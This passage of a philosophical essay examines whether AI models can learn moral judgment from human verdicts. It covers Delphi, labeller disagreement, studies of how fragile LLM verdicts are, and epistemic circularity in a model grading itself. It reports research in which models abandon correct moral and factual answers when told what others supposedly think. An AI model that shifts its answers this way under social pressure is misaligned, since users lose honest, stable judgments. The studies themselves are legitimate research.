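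Baum and Slavkovik distinguish this from the task of combining the considerations within a single case. Their example is a content filter that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Protecting children counts against leaving it up, while public access and the preservation of history count in favour. If the filter requires at least two considerations in favour of an option, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Human labellers combine the considerations in their heads, perhaps each in a different way, and a vote records only their conclusions. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want developers to state their choices openly and be ready to revise them.

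Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, consider three ways of giving a system its values: crowdsourcing verdicts from many people, training the system on human feedback about its answers, and giving it a written constitution of principles. They argue that all three fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, because none gives the people affected a good reason to accept the system's controversial outputs. The reason could be epistemic, if the method were likely to find the right answer, or political, if it were a legitimate way to decide for everyone. Clara has neither kind of reason to accept a verdict just because two strangers outvoted her. Their standard is demanding, since courts and parliaments also make decisions that reasonable people think are wrong. But citizens can appeal against a judgment or vote a government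 out, and they rarely have a similar way to challenge labellers' decisions.

One response is to keep the disagreement in the labels. Developers could train a model to predict how opinion divides, so that it distinguishes a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one, and users could see when a verdict is disputed. But recording only the percentages for each case would lose Anna's, Ben's and Clara's individual views. Two thirds of the judges permit each lie in the table, and the percentages would be the same if two people permitted all three lies and the third permitted none. Developers therefore have to record who gave each verdict, and preferably why.

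Some of the preserved disagreement will come from carelessness. Asking people about the same case again after a few weeks helps to separate slips from real objections, since Ben will probably repeat an objection he believes in and may not repeat a slip. This takes more time and money than a single vote. Sometimes a single answer is still necessary. A hospital that consults the model about what doctors may tell their patients has to adopt some policy, but it will at least know that Clara objects and why.

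## What have models trained on human verdicts learned?

The most direct way to find out what a model can learn from people's verdicts is to train it on many of them and test it. Jiang and colleagues did this with Delphi, which they released in October 2021 and described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. General-purpose language models now give moral verdicts too, although they learn mostly from ordinary text and from feedback on their answers. Both kinds of model often agree with people, but it is harder to tell whether their verdicts follow consistent principles.

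### Training Delphi

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Further training on questions about everyday life produced a model called Unicorn, which Jiang and colleagues then trained on their 1.7 million judgments. They chose Unicorn because verdicts often depend on facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous.

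Delphi scored 92.8% agreement on a sample of 1,000 unseen examples, with crowdworkers deciding whether its written answers were plausible. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the researchers included worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, and they favoured Delphi, the only one of the three trained on judgments from the same collection as the test examples.

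Delphi needed few labels to achieve most of its success. On a larger test, it reached 86.9% agreement when trained on a thousandth of the data and 93.2% when trained on all of it, which removed about half of the remaining errors. The variety of the examples also mattered. Training on a mixture of bare acts, such as "speaking", and acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", produced 89.7% agreement, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare acts seven times as large.

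Delphi often changed its verdict when the context called for a different one. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classified helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. A model that relied on single words such as "killing" or "helping" would have missed these differences. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When they added context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

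Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi made errors on unusual questions that people rarely get wrong, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs." Its judgments about customs were also uneven. It correctly called a kiss on the cheek a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### Checking the model against a principle

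Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi would deny rights to some social groups. They paired each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so they counted any disagreement with a statement as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105.

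Delphi's error rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and was also above average for people from some regions in conflict. It made no errors about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Some of its errors concerned privileged groups, including rich people.

This test applied a stated principle to a model trained on cases. Jiang and colleagues did not ask labellers whether homeless people have each right. If they had, and most labellers had said no for one of the rights, Delphi's "no" would have counted as a correct prediction. On this question the researchers trusted the principle more than any labels they might have collected, as a methodist would. Few people would object to that choice, but it means they found these errors using a standard that did not come from learning from cases.

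The error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% when the statements claimed that a group *should* have a right. Jiang and colleagues infer that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Alternatively, Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the law. People in North Korea do lack many of these rights in practice, so a "no" might be accurate as a description. That can't explain all the errors, because some remained for homeless people and North Koreans even with the new wording. A later version of Delphi, with extra training on questions about social groups, had an error rate of 0.7% on the original statements.

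### Did Delphi learn consistent principles?

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır tested Delphi with questionnaires psychologists use to measure people's moral principles. Delphi's answers supported the principle that everyone's welfare matters equally, but never supported harming some people for the greater good. They also gave more weight to care, fairness and personal autonomy than to loyalty or community. These priorities are common among young, liberal, highly educated Americans, who probably supplied most of the labels.

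Fraser and colleagues then gave Delphi ten dilemmas to judge. A model that rejects harming some people for the greater good should object to diverting the runaway trolley, but Delphi's answer was "It's ok." It condemned the sacrifice in the other nine, including the one where a man is pushed into the trolley's path. Delphi may have learned to make an exception for diverting the trolley from people, since most of them make it too.

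Other verdicts were harder to reconcile with the questionnaires. Because Delphi had ranked autonomy highest, the researchers expected it to accept acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. It condemned all five such acts. These verdicts don't strictly contradict the ranking, since someone can rank autonomy above purity and still care about purity. But Delphi also classified 11 of 16 merely unconventional acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

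Some of Delphi's answers about principles contradicted each other. It gave negative answers both to the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and to the claim that such an action may be wrong, though one of the two must be true. The training data may be partly responsible. Delphi learned to assess general claims from rules of thumb, and situations from descriptions of acts. Its training rewarded matching the label on each example, whether or not the answers were consistent with each other.

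A model that gives one verdict on every question would leave out some people's views, even if it were perfectly consistent. Delphi's verdict on aborting a baby was "murder" in an early version and "acceptable" in a later one. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that language models tend to approximate majority opinion, and that when people strongly disagree about a dilemma, the models reproduce the range of human views poorly and draw on fewer values than people do.

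### When a prediction becomes a standard

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of what some people think, without endorsing those opinions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model is no longer only describing opinions once it judges new cases. Calling an act wrong says something about how people ought to behave, so they think a model that generates moral judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its developers intend.

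Talat and colleagues also reject an analogy with guessing games. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, anyone can check the average guess by weighing the ox, but an average of moral verdicts can't be checked this way. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share and a model could learn from their verdicts. Nobody would clearly be responsible for the model's verdicts, because the labellers never saw the new cases and don't control how the model uses their judgments.

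Wording Delphi's answers as predictions about its labellers would address part of this criticism. But developers can't control how others use a prediction, and people soon used Delphi's as standards of conduct. Other researchers used Delphi to keep a program from harmful acts in a text-based game, and Jiang and colleagues used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, though they warned that it was not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

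Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, require no moral judgment from the machine. This is good advice for many products but less helpful for a chatbot, because people ask chatbots directly whether something is wrong, and developers have to decide what kind of answer to give.

### Do language models notice what matters?

Delphi answered in a few words, but current language models can discuss a dilemma at length. MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the quality of such discussions. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a checklist of points a good analysis should cover. Strong models typically scored only about 60% to 75%.

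Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores make the models look worse than they are. A good answer to a dilemma needn't mention everything relevant, so they asked models to write checklists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule against requiring one particular line of argument. After two models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

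The checklists are good evidence that models can identify considerations that bear on a case. The higher scores are less convincing, because general criteria are easier to satisfy and both models that rewrote the criteria were also among the 13 tested. A model may also be able to do well on the checklists by producing a long list of plausible points, since a small model with 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as far larger models.

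Someone can also know all the relevant considerations and still weigh them badly. In the terms Ross's followers use, a model may have learned many contributory standards without learning to reach sensible verdicts from them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis.

### How easily do verdicts change?

If a model weighs considerations consistently, its verdict shouldn't depend on who tells the story or how someone asks the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts without changing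 the central conflict. Two people checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the instructions.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
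| The same instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| A request for open-ended advice, with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Across three identical runs, the models' verdicts varied in 8.3% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that most of the effect of small edits is noise of this kind. They may slightly overstate the role of noise, since GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models, varied across identical runs in only 3.9% of cases, but small edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

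Noise can't explain the effect of changing the point of view. But the rewritten posts also dropped the forum's special vocabulary, so some of the effect may come from the model no longer recognising the kind of text. The figure for open-ended advice is also uncertain, because a model had to infer a verdict from each piece of advice, and two people doing the same task chose the same category only 66.1% of the time. Still, the difference was large. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they gave advice freely.

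In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four gave the verdict that he was at fault. His confidence might be evidence about his character, but he treated her the same way in both versions.

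Cases like this one, where a model initially blamed nobody, were the least stable. Rewriting changed the verdict in 54.0% of them, but in only 8.9% of cases where the model had blamed the other party. So the models were least reliable on unclear cases, which are the ones people are most likely to want advice about.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied a different influence, being told what other people think. They asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral two-answer questions and collected 972,000 responses. A note above each question claimed that experts, or most respondents, favoured one of the answers. On factual questions, the most forceful notes led models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. The average ratio between the two rates was 1.58 for factual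 questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time before anyone put pressure on them. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, it will change its "right" and "wrong" answers under pressure at about the same rate, and the ratio will be close to 1.

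At least seven of the nine models gave the same answer on about two thirds of the moral questions, so they weren't simply guessing, but those shared answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. The models may have been responding to something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. GPT-4's answers had matched Delphi's test labels 79.5% of the time, and some of those labels came from the same collection that Kim and Flanigan used. The format of the questions is therefore a more likely explanation for the poor match than ignorance of common moral views.

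The models reversed more than a third of their moral answers when given an unsupported claim about what others think. They reversed about half when asked to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and about a sixth when told not to conform to outside opinion. Kim and Flanigan suggest that models may learn morality largely from reports of what people approve of, so they treat another such report as evidence rather than pressure.

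Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since replaced these with much stronger ones, but greater ability alone may not make verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models designed to reason at length before answering, and these still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

### Do models follow the principles they state?

Asking a model for its principles shows how it will judge a case only if its verdicts match the principles it states. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the two for ten language models and 47 people. They used a standard psychological questionnaire to measure how strongly each model and person endorsed ten general values, such as security, power and benevolence. Then they presented dilemmas from Reddit posts, each with four possible actions that expressed different values, and counted how often the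 models and people chose each value over the others.

The values that models state only partly predict the actions they choose. A model that rates benevolence far above power may not choose benevolent actions far more often. The correlation between stated values and choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. The models' mismatch can't be mainly due to ignorance of what the values mean. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time.

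A correlation of 0.32 doesn't measure how often a model breaks its own principles. Someone can value benevolence highly and still recommend caution when a stranger asks about investing their savings. The ten models also made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, although their questionnaire answers varied more. This suggests that the choices depended heavily on which actions the dilemmas offered, and that any model would have shown a similar gap between its answers and its choices.

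Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for direct contradictions. They told three fairly small models to reason as a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist or a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same scenario, and the researchers translated its answers into formal logic to compare them. The share of contradictory pairs of answers ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may be defensible, because the three versions raised slightly different moral tensions. The test also measures how well a model applies an assigned theory, which may differ from how well it follows principles it states unprompted.

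*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), citing 2024 work by Nunes and colleagues, uses "moral hypocrisy" for gaps between a model's abstract principles and its judgments of concrete cases. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two more recent studies in which models' stated moral positions diverged from their decisions. But "hypocrisy" implies that the model has principles and fails to follow them, and a gap can arise in other ways.

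Some of the mismatch between principles and verdicts may be noise. Suppose a model's verdicts follow its principle except for a random one in ten. If we ask about 100 cases once each, about ten verdicts will contradict the principle. If we ask about each case five times and take the majority verdict, only about one will. People's choices are noisy too. When Huang and colleagues repeated some questions within a single session, participants chose the same action only 69.4% of the time, so a low correlation between people's reported values and their choices is unsurprising even if they sincerely hold those values.

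The principle may also have exceptions that the model didn't mention. A model that endorses "lying is wrong" but permits the householder's lie to the murderer is doing what most people do. We could check by asking the model to state its exceptions and testing whether the fuller principle predicts its verdicts on new cases. If the model has to add another exception after every wrong prediction, the principle only summarises verdicts the model has already given.

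Alternatively, the model may have learned to reproduce both the moral principles and the verdicts that people write down, without connecting them. Delphi showed signs of this. In early trials of one questionnaire, Fraser and colleagues found that it agreed with every statement, so its agreement is little evidence of how it would apply any of them. A better test is to change the principle, for example by training a model to endorse a different one, and see whether its verdicts on cases change accordingly. If they stay the same, the principle had no influence on them.

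A model's explanations of its verdicts may not show what it has learned. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 written explanations from cases where a model had abandoned a moral answer that matched the label. In 16.0% of them, the reasoning supported the original answer, but the model gave the other one. In 81.6%, the reasoning incorporated the claim about what others think. Such an explanation can agree with the verdict without revealing a principle the model would apply to the next case.

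There may also be no consistent principle to find. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's choices between values fit any ranking before comparing them with human judgments. If a model chooses fairness over loyalty, loyalty over purity, and purity over fairness, any ranking it gives of the three will conflict with at least one of those choices.

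## Can a model confirm its own moral reliability?

One easy way to check whether a model's verdicts are correct would be to have the model grade them itself. This seems worthless, but it is hard to explain why, because we seem to check our own eyes and memories in much the same way.

### Track-record arguments

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could justify believing that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The simplest way is a track-record argument, in which we take a large sample of beliefs formed by looking or listening, count how many were true, and infer that perception is reliable if the proportion is high.

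It is difficult to count how often perception is right without relying on perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking for myself or studying a photograph, but either way I am relying on perception, just as an eye specialist does when testing someone's sight. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets us make successful predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because we would still have to look to see whether the predictions came true.

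An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, as in "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable". The track-record argument is epistemically circular instead, because we rely on perception to know its premises. The premises themselves are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. A creature that could detect goldfinches without using any senses could give the same argument without circularity.

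Alston concluded that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing there is a tree in front of them whenever there looks to be one and they have no reason for suspicion. They can then be justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument before they have considered whether perception is reliable. If they then infer that perception is reliable, they have a justified belief in something they had taken for granted. But the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too.

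Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that same source. He thought perception, memory and reasoning were probably basic. A trained model isn't basic, because people can check its verdicts by judging the same acts themselves. Human moral judgment may well be basic, since nobody has found a way to calibrate it without relying on it. Developers who check a model against their own verdicts therefore avoid circularity about the model, but they can't check their own moral judgment in the same way.

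### Roxanne's gas gauge

Alston's conclusion looks less attractive when the source is something we could easily check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells a story that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge indicates. The gauge is very reliable, but she has no idea whether it is. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and from this she infers that the gauge was right. She does this every day for a while, finds that the gauge has never been wrong, and concludes that it is reliable.

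Roxanne is bootstrapping, and she seems to have learned nothing about the gauge. But according to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, she has done everything correctly. Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and so is inferring a general rule from many cases. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. We also can't explain Roxanne's mistake by saying her argument wouldn't persuade a doubter, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

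Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble affects not just reliabilism but every theory on which a source can give you knowledge even if you don't know that the source is reliable. On such a theory, Roxanne can first learn from the gauge how much gas she has, and then use that knowledge to show that the gauge works. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

Accepting the principle is not enough to stop Roxanne, however. It requires her to know that the gauge is reliable, but she might come to know this at the same moment as she learns what is in the tank. Some coherentists think that beliefs become knowledge together, once they support one another well enough. If they are right, Roxanne could follow the same steps as before and count her beliefs as knowledge only at the end.

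To rule this out, we have to strengthen the principle so that she must know the gauge is reliable *before* she can learn anything from it. She could check the gauge with a dipstick, but she would first have to know that her eyes are reliable, and for that she would need another source she already knew to be reliable. She has a limited number of sources, so she would eventually have to reuse one. This is Montaigne's wheel, and it leads to scepticism. The strengthened principle also seems to demand too much thought. A toddler who has never wondered whether eyes are reliable still seems to know where the cup is. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, similarly accuses theories that deny such knowledge of over-intellectualising.

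Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, shows that the same dilemma affects almost any inquiry. When you check the time on your watch, you presuppose that it hasn't stopped. If you first need separate evidence for every such presupposition, you can never begin. But if you don't need any, you could apparently look at the watch, learn that it is noon, notice that the watch shows noon, and conclude that it is working.

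### A test that could not have failed

One explanation of Roxanne's mistake is that her test could not have shown the gauge to be unreliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this a "no-lose investigation" and gives the example of a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. Every story the jester tells happens to be true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard much the same stories if it had been false.

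Titelbaum defines a no-lose investigation of a claim by three conditions:

1. Before investigating, you are not justified in believing the claim.
2. You know in advance that the investigation won't justify you in believing that the claim is false.
3. You know in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify you in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow all three conditions to hold, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss. Vogel had doubted a similar diagnosis because the process by which I know that I am conscious could never lead me to believe that I am not, yet there is nothing wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that I never lack justification for believing that I am conscious, so the first condition doesn't hold.

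Probability gives a simple version of the same idea. Let E be the result that every gauge reading matched Roxanne's belief about the tank. By Bayes' theorem,

P(reliable | E) = P(E | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(E).

Roxanne takes her beliefs about the tank from the gauge, so E is certain whether or not the gauge is reliable. P(E | reliable) and P(E) are therefore both 1, which leaves

P(reliable | E) = P(reliable).

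If Roxanne thought at the start that the gauge had a 50% chance of being reliable, she should still think so no matter how many times she reads it. Comparing the readings with a dipstick could raise her confidence, but only because it could also lower it. Suppose a reliable gauge has a 90% chance of matching the dipstick on ten days in a row, while an unreliable one has a 10% chance. Ten matches would raise the probability that the gauge is reliable from 50% to 90%, and any mismatch would lower it to 10%.

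Some circular tests can detect certain kinds of error. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) describes a man who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and taking each to be the colour it looks. If the cards seemed to change colour as he watched, he would have a reason to distrust his eyes. But if red things always looked green to him, he would notice nothing wrong. The test can therefore reveal erratic colour vision, but not colour vision that is consistently wrong.

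Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, locates the mistake earlier. Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full because the gauge reads "full". It is then hard to deny that she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day, that it was right on all ten days, and finally that it is reliable. Since that last step is unacceptable, Barnett thinks we should reject the initial supposition. On his view, we shouldn't trust a questionable source about anything, so using one to assess itself is no worse than using it for any other purpose. This view is stricter than Titelbaum's. It implies that someone with no prior reason to think a model reliable shouldn't accept even one of its verdicts, whether or not they go on to draw conclusions about the model.

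### When a model grades itself

Suppose two models judge all eight types of act from the earlier example of three yes/no questions. One has learned that deceiving is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. The other has learned the absurd mismatch rule, so it condemns truthful fire warnings. If each model grades its own verdicts by applying its rule again, both score eight out of eight. But they disagree about two of the eight types, so at least one of those scores must be wrong.

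Real models are less consistent than this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts vary even between identical runs, so a model that reviews its own work will sometimes disagree with itself. Like the colour-card test, self-grading can therefore expose erratic judgment. A low score would be a good reason to distrust the model, but a model could also score high by making the same mistakes each time.

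We can use a model's inconsistency to set an upper limit on its accuracy without making any moral judgments ourselves. In the same research, moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. At that rate, asking about 1,000 cases both ways would give 2,000 verdicts, and the two verdicts would differ in about 225 cases. If each case has only one correct verdict, at least one verdict in each of those 225 pairs must be wrong, so accuracy across all 2,000 can't be higher than about 89%. Inconsistency doesn't set a lower limit, because a perfectly consistent model could be wrong about every case.

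An even quicker method is to ask the model whether its moral judgments are reliable. Barnett calls this "self-verification" and distinguishes it from bootstrapping. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer yes/no questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, and a fool would say it half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that the stranger is a knight only from one third to two fifths, because it makes it less likely that he is a fool but doesn't distinguish knights from knaves.

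Using a second model to grade the first helps little if both learned from similar text and labels, because they may make the same mistakes.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Testing a model on held-out human labels avoids bootstrapping, because the labellers reached their verdicts without consulting the model. The model can do badly, so doing well is evidence that it can predict how these labellers will judge similar cases. To treat the result as evidence that the model's verdicts are correct, we also need to know how often the labels are correct.

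Suppose that people label 100 acts as either wrong or permissible, that each act has one correct verdict, and that 80 of the labels are correct. A model matches 95 of the labels and departs from 5. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the model gets a case right whenever it departs from an incorrect label, and gets it wrong whenever it departs from a correct one. Its accuracy therefore depends on where the 5 departures fall:

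| Where the model departs from the labels | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 5 on correct labels | 80 − 5 = 75 |
| 4 on correct labels and 1 on an incorrect label | 80 − 4 + 1 = 77 |
| All 5 on incorrect labels | 80 + 5 = 85 |

We would expect the middle row if the departures were unrelated to whether the labels were correct, since four fifths of the labels are correct. Without knowing how many departures fall on correct labels and how many on incorrect ones, we can say only that the model's accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

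Even this range depends on the assumption that 80% of the labels are correct, which we can't infer from the agreement figure. If only 40% were correct, a model with the same 95% agreement would be right between 35% and 45% of the time. Held-out agreement puts the model's accuracy within five percentage points of the labellers', but it doesn't measure how accurate the labellers are.

A model's verdicts can also get worse as its agreement with the labels increases. If all 5 of the model's departures from the labels corrected mistakes, further training that made it match every label would reduce its accuracy from 85% to 80%. Developers who looked only at held-out agreement would record this as an improvement.

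### Can a benchmark measure how ethical a model is?

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a scoring method that developers use to compare systems. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. Part of their argument concerns moral dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, which some researchers have used as test questions. Philosophers invented these dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories and intuitions. A utilitarian would sacrifice one person to save five both by diverting the trolley and by pushing someone in front of it, while a follower of Kant would object at least to the pushing. Marking one answer as correct therefore means siding with one moral view over another.

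LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that such benchmarks take for granted moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Researchers usually haven't defended this view, so they are begging the question when they report that a system gave the ethical answers. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values rather than ethics, because this forces researchers to say which values they are testing for, and whose.

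Someone who rejects moral realism can still call a verdict mistaken by the standards of a particular community, and can build a benchmark to measure that, so the objection about realism is less decisive than it looks. LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion about ethics is easier to defend by pointing out that even realists have no agreed way to find the correct answers. They mention research that found labelling errors in an average of 3.3% of the examples in some of the most widely used datasets, including a large collection of photographs. People can find mislabelled photographs by looking at them again, but they have no comparable check for moral labels.

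A benchmark can still show that a model's moral judgment is badly wrong. If a model labels beating a prisoner for fun acceptable, few people will want a theory of moral truth before deciding not to use it. They will trust their own verdict over the model's, as an epistemological particularist would. But getting such easy cases right is only weak evidence of good judgment in either a model or a labeller.

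### Reliabilism and Sosa's two levels

Reliabilists can accept that easy knowledge is knowledge, and James Van Cleve has argued that the only alternative is scepticism. On this view, if a model is reliable, someone who trusts its verdicts can have a justified belief that it is reliable, even if the only evidence is the model's own grades. Becker (2013) argues in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* that the theory does not imply this, and that the problem arises only when "reliable" is understood too crudely.

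Even on the permissive version, the argument can't persuade a doubter. Alston later compared it to being offered "a stone instead of bread", because we could equally say of crystal-ball gazing that, if it is reliable, we can use its record to show that it is. We wanted to know which sources to trust, and we can't use the argument to tell the good ones from the bad. A reliabilist can say that a person who trusts the better of the two toy models has a justified belief and a person who trusts the other doesn't, but neither person can tell whether theirs is the better model.

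The permissive view also gives less support to existing models than to Roxanne's gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reason to distrust a source undermines the beliefs we get from it, and that we can't restore our trust by relying on those same beliefs. Roxanne had no reason to distrust her gauge, but people who know that small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's verdict have a reason to distrust the model. Until they address that reason in some other way, the model's approval of its own verdicts can't justify their trust.

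Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal from reflective knowledge to keep what is right in both reliabilism and Cohen's principle. On his view, only reflective knowledge requires us to know that our faculties are reliable. Critics including Cohen and Van Cleve reply that this still makes reflective knowledge too easy to get. Roxanne can follow the same steps as before, using her animal knowledge about the tank to reach animal knowledge that the gauge is reliable, and then fit the two together into reflective knowledge.

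Wright adds that we can't reasonably be more confident in a result than in what it presupposes. Sosa suggested that seeing a red wall might slightly strengthen our justification for thinking that the wall's appearance shows its real colour. Wright imagines asking someone why they think the lighting isn't misleading, and being told that the wall looks red. That isn't a reason, because a white wall under red light would look the same.

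For a model, Sosa's second level might be an account of how it reached its verdicts and why its training made them trustworthy. This could give someone a justified belief that is better organised than reliabilism requires, but only if the verdicts are reliable. The account couldn't persuade a doubter, since the model that learned the mismatch rule could produce an equally coherent account of itself.

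### Trust without evidence

Wright himself holds that we may trust some sources without any evidence that they are reliable, which he calls "entitlement". Every inquiry takes something for granted, and checking everything first would rely on further assumptions or on the same ones. For example, any attempt to justify a basic rule of logic will probably use that rule. Wright therefore revises Cohen's principle so that a source can give us knowledge only if we know or may rationally trust that it is reliable. This prevents bootstrapping, because we need that trust before we can learn anything from the source and so can't justify it by consulting the source.

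Wright says that entitlement has no direct connection with the likelihood of truth, so it permits us to rely on a source without giving evidence that the source is reliable. Duncan Pritchard objects that entitlement shows only that trusting our faculties is practical, which a sceptic can accept. Entitlement also would not help persuade someone who doubts a particular source.

Entitlement also probably doesn't cover models. As Titelbaum reads Wright, we are entitled to trust fundamental sources such as perception, but Roxanne would still need evidence that her gauge is reliable. A model is like the gauge because we can do without it and can compare its verdicts with our own. People might be entitled to trust their own moral judgment, because they can't examine any moral question without it, but they would still need evidence before trusting a machine that imitates it.

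Cohen reached a similar position with a different argument. If you can reasonably infer that a card is red from its looking red, then you can work out before looking at any card that if it looks red, it probably is. You therefore have some reason to trust your colour vision from the start, and looking at the cards doesn't strengthen that reason. Cohen admits that this has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat", since you seem to learn something about the world by thinking alone. If he is right, people are justified in believing that perception is reliable, but their justification wouldn't persuade a doubter. To extend this argument to a model, we would have to show that its judgment that an act is wrong is by itself a good reason to believe that the act is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

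### Partly independent checks

Roxanne's most useful option is to check her fuel gauge against a dipstick. This wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who doubts her eyes, but it could show her that the gauge is broken. Titelbaum complains that philosophers often recommend independent checks without saying what makes a check independent. For testing a model, the main requirement is that the check be unlikely to go wrong in the same cases as the model, just as touch can check sight because the two are unlikely to fail together.

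Suppose that two labellers judge the same 100 acts as wrong or permissible and agree on 68 of them. Suppose also that they are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability p, they will both be right with probability p² and both be wrong with probability (1 − p)², so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68.

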